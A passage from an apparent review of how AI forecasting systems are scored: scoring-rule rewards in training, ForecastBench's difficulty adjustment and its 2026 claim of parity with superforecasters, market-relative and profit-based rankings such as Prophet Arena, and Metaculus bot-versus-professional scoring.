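| Brier | Beta(2,8) | Brier | Brier |
| Log | Beta(2,8) | Brier | Log |
| Spherical | Spherical | Brier | Brier |
| Beta(2,8) | Beta(2,8) | Brier | Log |
| Beta(8,8) | Spherical | Brier | Brier |

With the median of five answers, the Brier-trained model wins under every rule. With a single answer, it beats the log-trained model on both the Brier score and the log score, although other models beat both. The order of these two models reverses between the two scores only when all five answers are scored separately. In 5 of the 15 cases, the winner was trained on the rule used to score it, compared with an average of 3 under random matching.

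Turtel and colleagues also trained the Brier and log versions three more times each, changing only the random seed.

| | Brier score, three runs | Average | Log score, three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-trained | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 | −0.5263, −0.5268, −0.5195 | −0.5242 |
| Log-trained | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | **0.1651** | −0.5096, −0.5099, −0.5184 | **−0.5126** |

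On average, the log-trained models did better than the Brier-trained models on both scores, even though the original Brier-trained model had led on the Brier score. The Brier-trained runs differed from one another by up to 0.0047, nine times that original lead, so neither reward is clearly better when judged by the Brier score.

The evidence is stronger for the log-trained model's lead on the log score. All three log-trained runs beat all three Brier-trained runs, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the reward made no difference. This suggests that the reward matters, but every run used the same test questions, and in the original experiment the lead disappeared when the forecast was a single answer or the median of five. The log-trained runs also had a lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, although one had a higher error than the best Brier-trained run.

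Models with similar Brier scores can make different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the difference in Brier scores into bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), information (how well forecasts track what happens), and noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). In the repeated runs, the Brier-trained models had a 2.5% advantage from information but lost 2.3% through noise and 1.2% through bias. The researchers estimated a probability above 99.9% that each difference was real, though this estimate depends on the statistical model and on only three runs per reward.

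This pattern could explain why the Brier-trained model did so well with the median of five answers. Combining answers removes some noise but cannot add information the model lacks. Taking the median improved the Brier-trained model's Brier score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026. Someone who runs a model several times and takes the median may therefore prefer a different model from someone who acts on a single answer.

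The experiment cannot show that the weighting of thresholds caused the differences among the five models. The rewards also varied in size. The log reward could range over 6.9 points, the Brier reward over 1 and the Beta(8,8) reward over 0.5. Turtel and colleagues used one learning rate for all five models and deliberately left the rewards unscaled, so the Beta(8,8) model may have done poorly partly because its reward gave a weaker training signal. The models also wrote answers of very different lengths, from an average of 363 tokens (short pieces of text) for the spherical reward to 2,692 for Beta(8,8). A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate for each rule and repeat all five versions, not just two, with several seeds.

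## ForecastBench and the claim of parity with superforecasters

Turtel and colleagues could compare their models' scores directly because every model answered the same 965 test questions. Scores on ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters, cannot be compared this way. The benchmark, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks AI systems that join at different times against superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably caught up with them, a claim that depends on a method for comparing forecasts of different events.

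### Dataset questions and market questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only questions about events that have not happened when the forecasts are due, so that no model could have trained on the answers. The organisers release a new set of questions every two weeks, and their software checks for outcomes and updates the leaderboard each night.

Each round now has 500 yes/no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data on subjects such as share prices, inflation and armed conflict. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives an example from September 2025 about whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are market questions from four prediction platforms, such as whether US health authorities would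 report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. Forecasters give one probability for each market question but up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

The overall score gives market questions and dataset questions equal weight. The human question set had 200 questions, of which 90 were market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recomputed the scores from the benchmark's published code and data and reported that 57 of the market questions had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters also had 521 results on dataset questions, so each of their resolved market questions counted about nine times as much as each dataset result.

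ForecastBench has three leaderboards. The baseline board tests language models without tools or market prices. The tournament board lets developers add web search, extra training or combinations of models, and it gives entrants a recent market price for each market question. New systems appear on the tournament board after 50 days, because the institute found that rankings on market questions were fairly stable by that point. Before then, they appear on a preliminary board, which scores only dataset questions and requires 225 results, usually about ten days' worth.

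### Scoring forecasts of different events

In the first round, people and models answered the same 200 questions, so raw Brier scores were enough to rank them. The superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001). Raw scores were no longer comparable once new models began answering new questions, because some events are much harder to predict than others.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance on ForecastBench questions. Murphy's forecasting system scored 73.3 on questions from two rounds, on a scale where 100 is perfect. xAI's Grok 4.20 answered only the first round and scored 70.5. Murphy's system scored 71.9 on that round alone, so half of the 2.8-point gap came from the extra questions. The other half could easily be chance (p = 0.51).

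ForecastBench corrects for this with a difficulty adjustment. For a market question on the tournament board, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The organisers subtract it from the forecaster's squared error on the same question and average the differences. They then add the average difficulty of all market questions, which returns the result to the usual Brier scale:

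adjusted Brier score = average of (forecaster's squared error − market's squared error) + average market squared error over all questions.

Suppose forecaster A answers easy questions and forecaster B answers hard ones, and the average difficulty of all questions is 0.10.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Brier score | **0.05** | 0.14 |
| Market's Brier score on the same questions | 0.04 | 0.16 |
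| Difference | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.11 | **0.08** |

A has the better raw score, but B ranks first after the adjustment, having done better than the market on a hard set.

The superforecasters' results show why the adjustment matters. On the 57 resolved market questions they answered, their raw Brier score was 0.0830, better than the market price's 0.1003. But the market price averaged 0.0769 over all the benchmark's market questions, so a comparison of raw scores would have ranked the superforecasters behind the market.

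Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from the entrants' own scores. They use a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. The model is fitted by finding the numbers that best match all the scores. Suppose A scores 0.10 on a question where C scores 0.20, and B scores 0.04 on a different question where C scores 0.05. A beat C by 0.10 and B beat C by 0.01, so the model puts A 0.09 ahead of B, even though B has the better raw score.

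This method depends on C being equally good on both questions. If C is a language model that knows less and less about current events, its score on the later question might be 0.08 instead of 0.05. The later question would then look harder than it was, and B would gain 0.03 without forecasting any better. To limit this effect, the organisers stop using a model to estimate difficulty once a year has passed since its training data ended. The problem matters for the comparison with people because, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. They were connected only through models that came between them.

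### Testing the adjustment

The institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. Dominus quotes the rank correlations between that ranking and the ranking each score produced.

| Score | Rank correlation with the true order |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | **0.91** |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses the peer score, which compares each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. The skill score in the test measured absolute improvement over a reference forecast. In some simulations, the market's errors were a poor guide to how hard the forecasters found the questions, so the adjusted score's advantage was not limited to ideal conditions.

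Dominus found that when the market's squared error rises by 0.05, the average entrant's rises by only about 0.034. The adjustment subtracts the full 0.05, as if the questions were equally harder for everyone, so it gives the average entrant about 0.016 of undeserved credit for facing harder questions. That is nearly as large as the superforecasters' entire margin over the market, which was 0.0173.

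One reason is that a cautious forecaster has a smaller error than the market when the market strongly favors the wrong outcome. If an event happens after the market gave it a 10% chance, the market's squared error is 0.81, while a forecaster who said 30% has a squared error of 0.49.

The bias seems to be much smaller for the best forecasters, whose margin over the market varied less with difficulty. Dominus estimated that the superforecasters' mix of questions had worsened their adjusted score by only 0.0006. Dominus sorted questions by how close the market price was to 50%, so the estimate would miss anything else unusual about the July 2024 questions.

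### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the institute began publishing scores on a new scale:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, someone who always says 50% scores 50, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 0. At the time, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.086 and the best AI systems had 0.103, which convert to 70.6 and 67.9 on the index. A score of 70.6 is what someone would get by giving 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that does not. It does not mean that the superforecasters were right 70.6% of the time.

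Switching to the Brier Index left the order unchanged but moved the predicted date of parity. Kučinskas and colleagues had fitted a straight line to the best models' Brier scores, which reached the superforecasters' level in March 2027. A straight line fitted to the Brier Index reached it in May 2027. The dates differ because equal gains on one scale are unequal on the other. Cutting a Brier score from 0.15 to 0.13 adds 2.7 points to the index, while cutting it from 0.10 to 0.08 adds 3.3. Steady progress on the index therefore means slowing progress on the Brier score, so the line fitted to the index predicts a later date. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that either line was correct. The two-month shift was also small compared with the 95% intervals, each about two years wide.

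They also originally wrote that the index was strictly proper, reasoning that it always rises when the Brier score falls. The institute published a correction after two readers objected. A rule can rank every set of results in the same order as a proper rule without being proper itself. Forecasters choose their reports before they know the outcome, so they care about their average score over possible outcomes, and taking a square root can change which report has the best average.

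The error is easiest to see with one question. The square root of a single squared error is the absolute error, and a forecaster who believes 70% minimizes the expected absolute error by saying 100%, as in the earlier example. With ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance of a "yes", the best probability to report for all of them is about 72%. With hundreds, the average Brier score is almost predictable, so the incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears.

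The ranking was unaffected because the institute averages the squared errors before taking the square root. Taking the square root of each squared error first would have ranked forecasters by their average absolute error. The order also matters when an analyst combines scores from the two types of question. Suppose forecaster A has Brier scores of 0.04 on market questions and 0.16 on dataset questions, while forecaster B has 0.09 and 0.10. Averaging the Brier scores and then converting the result to the index puts B ahead, by 69.2 to 68.4. Converting each score to the index first and then averaging, as Murphy does, puts A ahead, by 70.0 to 69.2.

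### A falling score for unchanged forecasts

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 on April 9, 2026 to 75.6 on August 10, although they made no new forecasts in those four months and their average difference from the market stayed at −0.0173. The index fell because the last step of the adjustment adds the average difficulty of all market questions, which rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as more questions resolved.

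The table shows both averages for the superforecasters and for the leading entry from the developer Cassi AI. Cassi's entry dates from May, so its April figure is what it would have scored in April.

| | Difference from the market | Index with April's average | Index with August's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | −0.0220 | 81.5 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 80.3 | 75.6 |

Adding the same number to every Brier score cannot change their order. The drift therefore did not cause Cassi's system to overtake the superforecasters on market questions, which first happened on June 29. But because of the drift, scores from different months cannot be compared, and the size of the gaps changes.

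Average question difficulty also affects percentage comparisons. In April, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by the superforecasting company Good Judgment, said that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', based on Brier scores of 0.059 and 0.039. With August's average difficulty, the same performances would have given scores of 0.079 and 0.060, a difference of about 33%. The differences from the market do not drift with average difficulty, so they are a better record of progress.

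### The parity claim of July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute made the claim on July 16 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The claim came before all three central dates the institute had extrapolated for overall parity (November 2026, March 2027 and May 2027), but within their 95% intervals. On the tournament leaderboard, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in a bootstrap test whose null hypothesis was equal accuracy.

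| Developer | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the direction tested, 41% of the time. This result is compatible with parity but does not establish it, because a test with too little data will rarely detect a real difference. To establish parity, the institute would have to decide how small a gap counts as equal and then show that the true gap is probably smaller.

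The announcement also reported that Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. AI systems had already matched them on dataset questions in May. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about unprecedented events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and past frequencies.

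Cassi's August lead over the superforecasters on market questions was 0.0047 on the Brier scale, well within the margin of error. The 95% intervals Dominus calculated for their differences from the market ran from −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. Since the two answered different questions, their errors should be roughly independent, which gives the lead a standard error of about 0.012, more than twice the lead itself.

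Cassi's system was also the best of many, and the highest score among hundreds is probably due partly to luck. Dominus counted 527 forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, nearly all of them AI entries. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster raised this objection in a survey that the institute published in February 2026, writing that with enough attempts, some AI system would eventually pass the human mark by chance.

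Rankings on the preliminary board had already changed in a similar way. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one still did by mid-April, after more questions had resolved. By July, 17 submissions ranked above them. Seventeen submissions are stronger evidence than one or two would be, although those from the same developer, such as the three from Torchcast at the top, are not independent.

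The institute listed most of these limits itself. It wrote that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warned that the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that became less reliable as the human forecasts aged.

### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in whether AI matches them. In April, it objected that commentators were citing the preliminary leaderboard, which leaves out market questions. Superforecasters then led the tournament leaderboard overall, and their lead was widest on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. The objection was sound at the time, but it does not apply to the July claim, which was based on the tournament leaderboard.

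Good Judgment's July reply, *Not So Fast*, focused on the human forecasters. It argued that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with people who had forecast once, two years earlier. Those people had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The company cited randomized trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. In April, it had said that an average of about eight superforecasters answered each ForecastBench question, under severe time pressure, while even its most basic contracts use at least 16.

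Parity on ForecastBench therefore means matching the median of a small group of skilled people working quickly. The benchmark cannot show how AI systems would do against a full team. The lack of updating matters less for the comparison, since AI systems are also scored on the forecasts they submit by each round's deadline.

The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute scores them against market prices from that year. Comparing them with AI forecasts from 2026 therefore assumes that market prices in 2026 are about as accurate, for questions of similar difficulty, as they were in 2024. If markets have become more accurate, AI systems must forecast better to get the same adjusted score, so the ranking understates their ability. It overstates their ability if markets have become less accurate. Neither the institute nor Good Judgment has measured whether market accuracy has changed.

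The AI systems have probably gained an advantage on dataset questions over time, because developers now know the templates and data sources and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters were seeing the questions for the first time. Good Judgment also complained that some market questions resemble dataset questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. A lead on such questions would be weak evidence of good judgment in unprecedented situations. The company added that the leading systems might be largely repeating the market prices they were shown, which has to be tested separately.

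### Waiting for a new human round

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had earlier reported that an AI system was indistinguishable from superforecasters when both answered the same questions, taken from ForecastBench's early rounds. The system's Brier score was 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But the system made its forecasts after the events, using a search tool meant to hide later information. The developers found that leaks affected 1.65% of search results, and even a few leaks could matter when the gap is only 0.003.

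The only way to avoid both problems is for people and AI systems to forecast the same future events at the same time. Metaculus did this in summer 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with revised dataset questions. Good Judgment doubts that one more round would settle the dispute and wants an ongoing contest in which both sides can update their forecasts.

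By early December the institute had apparently not published results from the new round. On November 19 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters. His source for ForecastBench was still the July announcement. The latest available scores on market questions, from August, are 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters.

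## Scoring AI forecasters against market prices

ForecastBench compares forecasters with the market price to adjust for question difficulty. But market prices are public, so a model can get a good Brier score by repeating them. Several groups have therefore tried to give credit only for improving on the price. Some measure trading profit, some subtract the market's score from the model's, and some measure how much a forecast adds when an analyst combines it with the price. The choice among these methods can affect rankings more than the choice between the Brier and log scores.

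### A better forecast that loses money

On a prediction market, a Yes contract pays $1 only if an event happens, and a No contract pays $1 only if it does not. A Yes price of 50 cents therefore implies a chance of about 50%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Yes price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60%, and two models forecast 45% and 90%.

| | Forecast of 45% | Forecast of 90% |
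|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true chance | **15 points** | 30 points |
| Expected Brier score | **0.2625** | 0.33 |
| Contract bought for 50 cents | No | Yes |
| Chance that it pays $1 | 40% | 60% |
| Expected profit | −10 cents | **+10 cents** |

The first forecast is closer to the truth but on the wrong side of the price. The second makes money even though it is less accurate than the price, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Any other forecast above 50% would earn the same 10 cents, because a trader who buys one contract per question considers only whether the forecast is above or below the price.

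### Prophet Arena's two rankings

The example comes from the paper that introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The researchers tested 23 models, counting different reasoning settings separately, on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. About three quarters of the events were in sports. Every model received the same news and market prices before forecasting. To calculate returns, they simulated a $1 bet on every question, betting Yes if the forecast was above the market price and No if it was below. A return of 0.94 means each $1 bet paid back 94 cents on average.

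The ranks below are out of 24, because they include the market price as an entrant.

| | Brier score | Rank | Average return | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (High) | 0.184 | **1** | 0.943 | 6 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 3 | 0.899 | 10 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | 0.864 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | 0.982 | **1** |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | 0.970 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | 0.884 | 14 |

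Across the 23 models, the two rankings have a rank correlation of only 0.15, which unrelated rankings would often produce by chance. Much of the disagreement may be noise in the returns. With 95% intervals of ±0.093 and ±0.104, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o are not clearly ahead of GPT-5 (High), whose interval is ±0.042. Returns are noisy because a winning $1 bet at a price of 5 cents pays $20. One such win in 1,000 bets raises the average return by 0.02, more than the gap between first and third place.

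No model broke even on average. Yang and colleagues also report the Sharpe ratio, which divides average profit by the standard deviation of profit to account for risk. Ranking by this ratio moved Claude Opus 4.1 from 1st to 14th and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 17th to 3rd. But the ratio is misleading for traders who lose money. An average loss of 5% gives a ratio of −0.10 if the standard deviation is 50% and −0.05 if it is 100%, so the trader with more variable returns ranks higher despite the same average loss.

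### The same forecasts under different betting rules

A return also depends on how much the trader bets each time. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, work out how to turn accuracy into profit. Some of them also worked on Prophet Arena, and Kagan works for Kalshi. In their Brier version, a trader with forecast *p* facing price *q* buys 2(*p* − *q*) Yes contracts, or No contracts if the number is negative. Before trading costs,

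profit = (market's squared error − forecaster's squared error) + (*p* − *q*)².

The last term is never negative, so a forecaster who beats the price on the Brier score also makes money. A forecaster who is less accurate than the price can still profit by disagreeing strongly with it. In the example above, the 45% forecast has an expected profit of −0.0125 + 0.0025 = −0.01, and the 90% forecast has −0.08 + 0.16 = +0.08.

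A more cautious betting rule reverses that result. Whatever the market price *q*, the trader puts a share of each dollar equal to the forecast probability *p* on Yes and the rest on No. If the event happens, each dollar becomes *p*/*q*. The logarithm of that is ln *p* − ln *q*, which is the forecaster's log score minus the market's. In the long run, wealth shrinks by about 2.5% per bet with the 45% forecast and by about 25% with the 90% forecast. When every model faces the same questions, ranking them by wealth growth under this rule always gives the same order as the log score.

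Gu and colleagues tested 18 newer model configurations on archived forecasts and prices. The letter B marks a particular prompt. The paper reports the differences between rules, and the returns for equal bets follow from those differences.

| | Brier advantage over the price | Rank | Return, Brier bets | Rank | Return, equal bets | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 | 1 | 38.9% | 1 | 8.6% | 1 |
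| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | 2= | 29.0% | 2 | 2.2% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.0188 | 12 | 5.9% | 8 | 8.3% | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −0.0342 | 18 | 5.6% | 9 | −2.7% | 15 |

Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash swapped 2nd and 8th place when only the bet sizes changed. Under the Kelly criterion, which bets a share of current wealth that grows with the gap between forecast and price, Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) lost everything. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 1,250%, but the confidence interval ran from a nearly total loss to a gain of more than 200 million percent. The configurations answered different sets of events, so comparisons between them also reflect differences in the questions. Comparing the same configuration under different rules avoids this problem.

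Returns can also depend on where the models trade. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31%. The same models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket, another prediction market, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the exchange. The models started on Polymarket four weeks later and could search the whole exchange, whereas on Kalshi they had a fixed list of 29 series of markets.

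Profit and accuracy sometimes produce the same ranking. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared forecasts of the 2024 US election. In the national presidential race and the battleground states, exchanges ranked first on both measures, followed by bookmakers and then poll-based models.

### Why subtracting the market's score leaves the order alone

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, argue that profit mixes forecasting skill with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Their benchmark instead reports the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so a model that copies the market price gets zero.

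This difference shows whether a forecaster beat the market, but it cannot change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions. Let *A* and *B* be two forecasters' average Brier scores and *M* the market's average on those questions. Their margins over the market are *M* − *A* and *M* − *B*, and the gap between the margins is

(*M* − *A*) − (*M* − *B*) = *B* − *A*.

The market's score cancels out, so the forecaster with the lower Brier score always has the larger margin, however accurate the price was. The same proof works for any score averaged over questions.

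Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, where the two rankings were identical every time. In the July 2024 round, the market beat all 130 model configurations, so the ranking by margin only showed how far each one fell short of the market. Fourteen of the top 15 configurations had the market price in their prompts, including the leader, a version of GPT-4o.

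Subtracting the market's score can change the ranking when forecasters answer different questions, because the market's score then differs between them. Among 23 superforecasters who had answered different selections of questions, the rankings by Brier score and by margin over the market had a correlation of 0.36. Subtracting the market's score doesn't change the ranking if the analyst already adjusts for difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, because it changes only the model's estimates of question difficulty.

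Subtracting the market's score still leaves small differences hard to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a benchmark needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true margin of 0.02 over the market, and about four times as many for a margin of 0.01.

### Information that the price does not contain

A forecast can be useful even if it is less accurate than the market price. Suppose the market prices 100 questions at 50%. One model copies the price, which adds no information, and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 95% or 5% each time and favors the correct outcome 70% of the time. Its Brier score is worse, 0.2725, because it is overconfident. But someone who knew its record could replace 95% with 70% and 5% with 30%, which would improve the score to 0.21 and beat the price.

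Vaticinus Research measures this kind of contribution by fitting two statistical models to the outcomes, one using only the price and the other using both the price and the forecast. The information added by the forecast is the second model's average log score minus the first's, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A gain of one nat multiplies the geometric average of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes by about 2.72. The overconfident model in the example adds 0.08 nats and the copier adds none, so this measure reverses their Brier ranking.

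Adding any variable to a statistical model, even random numbers, improves its fit to the data it was fitted on. With *N* questions, the expected false gain is about 1/(2*N*) nats, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. After subtracting this amount, Vaticinus Research found that frontier models added an average of about 0.001 nats over the 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026. The figure did not rise with newer models. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in the one round with published human forecasts. If the price gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, an extra 0.09 nats would raise that to about 55%, and 0.001 nats would raise it to 50.05%.

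The gap remained when Vaticinus Research compared both groups on the same 56 questions, but its 95% interval was wide, from 0.004 to 0.177 nats. The choice of price may also have favoured the superforecasters. The price that Vaticinus Research used had a Brier score of 0.131 on those questions. Dominus, the analyst who recomputed ForecastBench's scores, reports a better score, 0.100, for the price on the day forecasts were due, on nearly the same questions. This suggests that the preprint used the price shown to forecasters, which was ten days older. Superforecasters could have used news from those ten days or looked up the newer price, while most of the models had no search tools. Vaticinus Research acknowledges in the preprint that people may have gained by correcting known biases in market prices.

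Added information is also a poor way to rank individual models. When Vaticinus Research randomly split each round's questions in half and ranked the configurations on each half, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.87 for the Brier score but only 0.09 for added information. Vaticinus Research therefore uses added information to compare groups containing thousands of forecasts and recommends reporting it alongside the Brier score.

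The authors develop forecasting systems, so they may benefit from evidence that general-purpose models are not enough. The models they tested are also ageing, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 series, and the latest rounds had only about 40 to 100 resolved market questions each. Systems that do their own research may add more information to the market price. In a test on heavily traded markets, *AIA Forecaster* found that the price beat its AI system, but a blend that gave the AI about a third of the weight beat both.

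### The copier line

In August 2026 Dominus found that ForecastBench entrants would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index by submitting the price in their prompts unchanged. Dominus calls this score the copier line. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above the line, and Cassi AI's leading system scored 5.67 points above it.

ForecastBench runs its own models with and without the market price. Across 30 runs, including the price improved scores by a median of about 16 points. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by repeating the price.

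Dominus then used a bootstrap to test each of 527 forecasters against the market. If all 527 were exactly as accurate as the price, about 13 would still appear to beat it at the usual 95% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of such false discoveries among the accepted results, here to 5%. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list × 0.05 ÷ 527, and accepts that result and all those before it. If only one forecaster passed, its *p*-value would have to be below 0.0001, but if 40 passed, their *p*-values could be as high as almost 0.004.

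After this correction, 442 forecasters were worse than the market and none was better. Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the price forecasters were shown, but the scores are relative to the newer price on the due date. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the price shown, over 3,175 questions. Somewhat fewer than 442 forecasters would therefore probably have been worse than the price they saw.

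Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to beating the market, with uncorrected *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which was singled out because of its score on many of the same questions.

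The mix of questions also affects how models compare with the market price. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that models did best against the market when the price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. A benchmark with a larger share of questions priced near 50% would probably make the models look better against the market.

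### Trading profits and newer models

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, describes one founder's claim that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another's claim of beating the stock market by 25%. Founders who lost money have less reason to share their results, so these cases cannot show how AI traders usually perform. The post also suggests that AI systems can profit without forecasting better than top human forecasters, because they can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes.

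A trader can also skip questions, while a benchmark counts them all. Suppose a model's Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.01 on 90 questions and better by 0.05 on ten. The model is worse by 0.004 on average, so it ranks below the market on a leaderboard. It could still make money if it knew which ten to bet on.

Gu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they report losing models as well as winning ones. Five of their 18 configurations beat the market price on the Brier score, with 95% intervals for the margin entirely above zero: two versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Gu and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests. Only one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro passes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when *p*-values are estimated from the published intervals. It beat the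 market price by 0.0039 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0063).

The simulated returns of those five configurations, 26% to 39%, assume the trader's orders never move the price. To test the method with real money, Gu and colleagues had Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It turned $200 into $361, an 80% return, but the return falls to 24% without the three best and three worst trades.

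## Bots and professionals in Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same new questions in the same season, whereas ForecastBench's superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. Unlike trading profits, Metaculus scores also don't depend on the size of bets. In its FutureEval series, AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, compete against ten professional forecasters with strong records on the platform. Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots.

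The results from summer 2026 seem to conflict. A team of ten bots was statistically tied with a team of ten professionals, four of the professionals beat every individual bot, and two AI systems finished first and second in the Cup. All three results use the log score, but they compare different forecasters and add up the points differently.

### Three scores built on the log score

Metaculus prefers log scores because one of its main goals is to forecast rare events with serious consequences, and the log score is sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two scores based on ln *p*, and FutureEval adds one for comparing two entrants. For yes/no questions, the formulas are:

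baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − the average of ln *p* among all other forecasters)

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*p* ÷ the opponent's *p*).

Suppose three people forecast an event that then happens.

| | Says 90% | Says 80% | Says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 84.8 | 67.8 | 0 |
| Peer score | 35.3 | 17.6 | −52.9 |
| Head-to-head against the 80% forecast | +11.8 | 0 | −47.0 |

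If the event had not happened, the 90% forecaster would have lost to the 80% forecaster by 69.3 points.

Peer scores on a question add up to zero. When everyone answers the same yes/no questions, ranking by total peer score gives the same order as ranking by log score, because each forecaster is compared with the same field. The baseline score can give a different order if the questions have different numbers of possible answers. A forecaster who gives the correct answer 90% beats one who gives it 80% by 17.0 baseline points on a yes/no question, but by 5.7 on a question with eight options. The head-to-head difference is 11.8 points on both questions.

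Scores can also depend on when forecasts are made. Metaculus normally averages a score over the whole period a question is open, counting zero for any time before the first forecast. In an example from Metaculus, a question is open for five days and resolves "yes". A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The average baseline score is 27, but the final forecast alone would have scored 68. FutureEval uses "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing when the question closes.

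### Ten professionals against ten bots

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 team contest, in which Metaculus ranked 173 bots on 198 questions that the professionals did not answer and put the top ten on a team. Metaculus then compared the bot team with the professional team on 99 other questions. A team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts on yes/no questions and the average of their distributions on numeric ones.

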